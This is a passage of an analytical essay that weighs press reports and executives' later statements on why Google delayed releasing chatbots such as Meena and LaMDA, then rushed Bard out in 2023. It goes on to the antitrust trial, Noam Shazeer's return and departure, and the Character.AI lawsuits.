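The New York Times did so first, on 20 January, eight days before Kruppa's story. *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Grant, 2023), which Khaleej Times reprinted at length, drew on an internal Google slide presentation. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. To do this, it had created a fast-track review, the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve AI projects more quickly. Teams developing AI would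 find ways to conduct their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

The Green Lane is evidence that Google was moving quickly. Letting developers review their own work is more worrying, because they have a stake in the result, but that alone doesn't change the standard. The plan to "recalibrate" does concern the standard, and Google gave some idea of what it meant elsewhere in the slides. For the search chatbot, Google still prioritized accurate facts, safety and getting rid of misinformation. For other products, it set a lower bar and would try to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading output rather than prevent it.

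Altman replied on Twitter that "'recalibrate' means 'increase' obviously". He called the change disappointing and said OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful. His reading is fair for the products Google held to a lower standard, but less clearly right for search. He was also a competitor, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT knowing it made things up.

Nobody has reported which of these standards Google applied to Bard. Krawczyk said Bard was not search, which would have put it among the products held to the lower standard, but there is no evidence that he said so for that reason.

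In the slides, Google also compared how well its tools identified hateful, toxic, sexual or violent content with OpenAI's published results. OpenAI did better in every category. This weakens the suggestion that Google had fallen behind only because it took more care, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT was safer overall.

The most serious allegations came after the launch, when Bloomberg published an investigation on 19 April based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google workers, reprinted as Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). (SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) described the sources as employees working on Bard, which Bloomberg had not said.) Bloomberg reported that employees who tested the chatbot before its release had called it "a pathological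 liar" and "cringe-worthy". One wrote that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its scuba-diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message saying "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

Google cited its staff testing as a sign of care, and the testing did find faults. Bloomberg didn't say whether Google had fixed the answers about planes and diving before 21 March, so it is unclear whether the public received similar ones.

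Bloomberg's best evidence of a lower standard comes from a December 2022 meeting of the group responsible for upholding the AI Principles. Google scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for release. Jen Gennai, who led the group, said engineers still had to reach 100% in some categories, such as child safety. But on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" instead of 99%. Here a named official describes a lower threshold, which is much more specific than a plan to "recalibrate". But she was speaking loosely, and Bloomberg didn't explain what the percentages measured or report Bard's score.

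In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled it, according to people familiar with the matter. The New York Times had reported earlier in April that two Google reviewers tried to stop the launch because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. The two reports probably describe the same episode, in which case two newsrooms support the account.

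Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided that a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers was appropriate. In her reply, she did not deny that the reviewers thought Bard was unready.

Executives can reasonably disagree with a recommendation, so overruling a reviewer does not prove that Google lowered its standards. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products, so there was no firm rule to break. Many of the complaints came from people whose ethics work had lost influence and who had reason to resent the change. Others at Google told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Nemade, the former product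 manager who had described Google's refusal to release Meena, said he saw "some positive changes" coming from OpenAI's pressure on the company.

The public record, which doesn't depend on unnamed sources, also suggests that Google became more tolerant of risk. In December Dean said the technology was not ready for a broad release because, among other faults, it made things up. In March Google opened a product based on a smaller version of the same model and admitted that it still made things up. The competition had clearly changed by then. The model may also have improved, but Google didn't claim to have solved the problem Dean described.

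Google's best defense is that Bard launched with a waitlist in two countries, which was not the broad release Dean had in mind. But employees told Bloomberg that leaders called new products "experiments" so that the public might forgive their faults. The waitlist lasted about seven weeks. Google dropped it in May and made Bard generally available, according to *Google Opens Bard AI Wait List* (Crouse, 2023).

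## April 2023 to 2026: pressure on Sundar Pichai and later evidence

Pichai gave Kruppa an interview on 4 April 2023, two weeks after Bard's waitlist opened, and the Journal published it on 6 April. In *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says search to feature Chat AI*, Kruppa (2023) reported that Google would add conversational AI to its search engine, as Microsoft had already done with Bing. Pichai said people would "absolutely" be able to ask Google questions and "engage with LLMs [large language models] in the context of search". He denied that chatbots threatened the search business, saying, "The opportunity space, if anything, is bigger than before."

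Much of the story was about investors' pressure on Pichai to cut costs. In January, Alphabet had announced about 12,000 job cuts, 6% of its staff and the largest layoffs in its history. Pichai said Google had not yet met the goal he set the previous September of becoming 20% more productive, and he wouldn't say directly whether more layoffs were coming. A week earlier, the chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, had told employees to expect savings on everything from the cafeterias to computing infrastructure. Google needs that infrastructure to train and run language models, and competition with OpenAI was making AI more expensive.

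Kruppa also asked why Google hadn't released a chatbot earlier. In an answer excerpted in Slashdot's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Says Search To Include Chat AI*, Pichai said Google had still been trying to find the right market. "We were iterating to ship something," he said, and "maybe timelines changed, given the moment in the industry". With that hedged answer, the chief executive conceded on the record that competition may have affected the release date. He didn't mention safety, fairness or accuracy, the reasons other people at Google had given. He also didn't explain why, in 2020, Google wouldn't let outsiders try Meena even in a limited way.

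Meyer (2023), in *It's time for Sundar Pichai to step up and be more clear*, complained that the interview revealed almost nothing that Pichai hadn't told investors two months before. That was true of Pichai's comments on search, but Meyer didn't discuss his answer about timing. Meyer also doubted Pichai's optimism because Google already had 93% of the world's search market. He thought its share could only fall, while Bing, with less than 3%, had nothing to lose.

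So far Pichai's denial has held up better than Meyer's doubts. According to Semafor's *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*, Google's revenue reached $110 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet averaged about $71 billion a quarter in 2022. The 2026 figure includes cloud computing and other businesses as well as search, but it is hard to reconcile with a collapse in advertising.

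### The merger and Brin's return

On 20 April Pichai merged Google Brain, part of Google's research division, with DeepMind, the London laboratory Google bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, took charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told his staff that they needed "to work with greater speed" and to simplify how they made decisions. He also promised safety and responsibility, and did not mention OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the rise of competitors such as ChatGPT set off the merger.

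The new unit's main project was Gemini, a model meant to counter OpenAI's GPT-4. Kruppa and Seetharaman reported in July that Brin was generally coming to the office three to four days a week to work with the researchers building it. He held weekly discussions of new AI research and, in a passage that 9to5Google quotes, "intervened in personnel matters, such as the hiring of sought-after researchers". His only official role was board member, but he was also Alphabet's second-largest individual shareholder. The Journal based its claim that Pichai welcomed the help on one person "familiar with his thinking", which is weak evidence. Brin stayed, and in February 2026 Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming".

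### What the antitrust trial could decide

The Justice Department's case against Google was mainly about the billions of dollars the company paid each year to be the default search engine on web browsers, including $26 billion in 2021. AI was relevant because the department had to show harm to consumers, and could do so by proving that Google had deliberately delayed a useful technology. In *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, Alba and Nylen (2023) noted that similar arguments had worked in the case that broke up AT&T in the 1980s.

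The department argued that Google had been holding back a chatbot, most likely because it feared losing its search monopoly. Google had the researchers and the technology for years but released no chatbot until Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into Bing. Google then had one on the market within weeks, which the department took as evidence that it could have released one earlier.

Raghavan, the head of search, gave the other explanation when he testified that Google had not yet considered it responsible to release the technology because its answers could be false or toxic. Another executive, Pandu Nayak, described similar caution inside the search engine. Google began using newer machine-learning systems there in 2015, but it never let them take over the ranking of results completely because that would be "risky for Google". This suggests Google was wary of such systems even where they weren't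 an alternative to its search results. But both men were defending their employer, and Alba and Nylen pointed out that executives who played down Google's AI in court had been praising it to investors.

Google's speed in 2023 fits either explanation. A company protecting its advertising would hurry once a rival threatened to take its users anyway. A company worried about its reputation would also hurry, because after ChatGPT the public was used to chatbots that made mistakes, and Google now risked looking slow as well as careless. The Information reported that legal reviews of new Bard features could start and end within a day, and that work that might once have taken a quarter now took a week. This shows that Google could shorten its procedures when it wanted to, but not why the longer ones existed.

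Neither side's explanation is enough by itself. Bard still produced made-up information when it opened to the public, so concern about factuality can't explain why Google judged a release irresponsible in 2022 and acceptable in March 2023. The department's theory doesn't easily explain why Google refused to give outside researchers access to Meena, since a few academics testing a chatbot would not have reduced its advertising revenue. The best evidence of a commercial motive would be a document from 2020 or 2021 in which an executive turned down a release and mentioned lost clicks, but Alba and Nylen described no such document.

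The judge's 2024 ruling that Google had illegally monopolized online search doesn't settle the matter either, because a company can break the law with its default contracts and still worry sincerely about toxic chatbots. He later decided that Google needn't change much about its business, partly because AI would bring it new competition. Bloomberg Law's *Don't Expect AI To Disrupt Google's Monopoly on Search* (2025) recounts an argument by the hosts of the business podcast *Acquired* that Bard's terrible debut therefore worked in Google's favor. If so, Google's slowness may have helped it in court, though nobody could have planned that in 2021.

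### The $2.7 billion return of Noam Shazeer

In September 2024 the Journal reported that Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back. Neither summary cited here names the reporters, so it's unclear whether Kruppa wrote the story. The payment was officially for a license to Character's technology, but people at Google widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for it, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Bring Back an AI Genius* (2024). International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer* adds that Google's own AI staff said they didn't know what the company would do with the technology, which also suggests that the license wasn't the main reason. Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal. De Freitas returned too, and Brin played a key role in the negotiations.

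The Journal's story repeated that executives had refused to release Meena over safety and fairness concerns. Its most useful new detail comes from people familiar with a memo in which Shazeer predicted that Meena could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. Executives who read it would have known that one of their best engineers saw the chatbot as a substitute for their main product, which makes the advertising motive somewhat more plausible. But Shazeer also predicted far more revenue than search was earning, and the summaries don't describe how anyone responded.

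The $2.7 billion is better evidence of what Google thought Shazeer was worth in 2024 than of what its earlier caution had cost. Technology companies were bidding extravagantly for AI researchers at the time, and Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, asked the Journal whether Shazeer was really "20 times as good as other people". Character's finances also cast doubt on the idea that Google had passed up an easy fortune. The startup had more than 20 million monthly users, yet it struggled to pay for developing its chatbots, and Shazeer had talked to Meta and other possible buyers. Google could have afforded the computing, but a popular chatbot would not necessarily have made money.

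The Journal also noted Brin's remark at a recent conference that Google had been too timid about releasing AI applications. He said the company now planned to develop and launch them as soon as possible.

### Later explanations from people at Google

Brin was blunter in a December 2025 talk at Stanford, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025). He said Google "for sure messed up" and had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", while OpenAI "ran with it", which he called a very smart insight. As a founder and board member, Brin had little reason to invent an embarrassing explanation, but he had given up his executive job in 2019 and may not have been present when anyone refused a release.

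Brin also said that Google didn't take the Transformer seriously enough when it published the design in 2017, and that it underinvested in the computing needed to build larger models on it. The March 2023 investigation is mostly about a finished chatbot that executives wouldn't release. If Brin is right, Google was also slower than it could have been to build better chatbots, and a less cautious release policy would not have fixed that.

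Despite his regret, Brin also cautioned against moving too early. When a student at the same event asked how to avoid his mistakes, he talked about Google Glass, the smart glasses he had tried to commercialize before they were cheap or polished enough. He said he had "jumped the gun" and advised students to develop an idea fully before they came under outside pressure to meet a schedule.

Pichai defended the delay at a conference in October 2025. According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he gave OpenAI credit for being first and said Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said the chatbot had not reached a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product". As in his 2023 answer to Kruppa, he described a company already working toward a release. But in 2023 he said Google was looking for a market,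 and in 2025 he talked about quality and risk. No independent evidence supports the "few months"; the closest is Lemoine's unconfirmed account of a release planned for May 2022.

Pichai's wording in 2025 also implies that Google's standard depended on what people would forgive. He said he was excited when ChatGPT came out because "I knew the window had shifted". Nick Fox, who runs Google's search business, later made much the same point to Semafor, saying that Google's brand required a competitor to go first and get people used to less reliable information. Nemade has also put more weight on reputation since he spoke to the Journal in 2023, when he cited Google's standards on safety and fairness. In Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, he names public relations concerns and the memory of Tay, Microsoft's disastrous chatbot, as the key issues. The explanations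 overlap, because an offensive reply violates those standards and also makes headlines. But a rival's release of something similar would give a company reason to relax if it worried mainly about embarrassment, and not if it worried mainly about harm to users.

Other accounts emphasize the business more. *Why Google fell behind in the AI race*, an episode of NPR's podcast The Indicator featuring Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, blames much of Google's trouble on the "innovator's dilemma", in which a successful company hesitates to sell a new product because it would undercut an old one. Hassabis used the phrase himself in 2026, telling Fortune that "if we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will". He was talking about what Google should do now, so the remark isn't evidence about LaMDA. Semafor thought the diagnosis had been premature, given Google's revenue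 and the large turnout of advertisers at its marketing summit. Strong sales in 2026 suggest that chatbots and advertising can coexist, but executives in 2021 couldn't have known that and may have feared they couldn't.

The report of a 100-day deadline for building Bard comes from *Inside Google's Two-Year Frenzy to Catch Up With OpenAI*, a 2025 Wired reconstruction by Paresh Dave and Arielle Pardes. The article covers the period after ChatGPT's release, so it is more useful for checking Kruppa's account of the hurry than his account of the earlier delay.

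### Shazeer leaves again

Shazeer, a vice president of engineering and one of the leaders of Gemini, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026. Moyo (2026), in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, quotes his statement, in which he called the move "a difficult decision" and praised his colleagues but gave no reason for leaving. Altman replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI's beginning.

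Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, found some support for reading Shazeer's departure as a repeat of 2021. Current and former employees routinely described Google DeepMind to him as bureaucratic and highly averse to risk. But Kahn acknowledged that Shazeer hadn't said why he left, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make senior staff very rich. Unlike in 2021, there is no report that Google had refused to release something Shazeer built. The Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic within days, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 5%.

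Alphabet's defenders told Kahn that a company with billions of users can't take the risks that OpenAI and Anthropic take. They added that it has profits to protect and a duty to shareholders not to jeopardize them needlessly. The Journal had reported a similar financial motive in 2023, but here Google's defenders offered it as a justification. They were speaking in general terms, though, and about 2026.

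It is still unclear how much Google's late start hurt the company. A month before Shazeer left, a New York Times article, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026), reported that 900 million people regularly used the Gemini chatbot, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Kahn thought Google's enormous reach would probably let it stay competitive as long as it roughly matched its rivals' technology, but he doubted that this strategy would keep the best researchers.

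### Character.AI and the case for caution

Character.AI seems to offer a natural experiment in what could have happened if Google had released its chatbot. Google's executives refused to release it, and the chatbot's inventors left and built a similar product, which the public used. The startup later faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

The lawsuits are the most serious evidence that caution was prudent. The families alleged that a chatbot had contributed to a child's death, a far worse harm than the embarrassment of a wrong answer about a telescope. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have had far more children to protect than Character did. Google's researchers had anticipated part of the danger, warning in the LaMDA paper that people treat humanlike chatbots as human.

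But the claims in a lawsuit are allegations, and Character is only partly comparable to LaMDA. Character offered role-play, which encourages long, emotional conversations. De Freitas and Shazeer had wanted to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, which most people use to set timers and check the weather. Google had also trained LaMDA to discard replies that broke Google's safety rules. The two companies could have made different choices about age limits, warnings and what to do when a user mentioned suicide. LaMDA in Assistant might have been safer for teenagers than Character was, or it might have done more damage because it reached more people.

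Character's money troubles in 2024 are even weaker evidence, because chatbots were expensive to develop and a startup can run short of money even if its product is harmless.

Bard is a closer comparison in some ways, since its first version ran on LaMDA. But it opened to adults on a waitlist in March 2023, and by 6 April, as Meyer mentioned, Google had moved it to a larger model, PaLM. The public therefore had a LaMDA chatbot from Google for roughly two weeks, which was too short to reveal the kind of harm alleged against Character. That April, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that users could easily trick Bard into producing misinformation, a problem much more like the ones Google's executives had worried about.

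Their recorded objections were to unsafe, biased and inaccurate replies. Nobody has reported that they refused a release because a lonely teenager might become attached to a chatbot. Character's history makes their general wariness look wiser than it did in March 2023, but it doesn't show that they foresaw this danger. Keeping LaMDA inside Google didn't prevent it either, because the two people most eager to release a chatbot could leave and build another.
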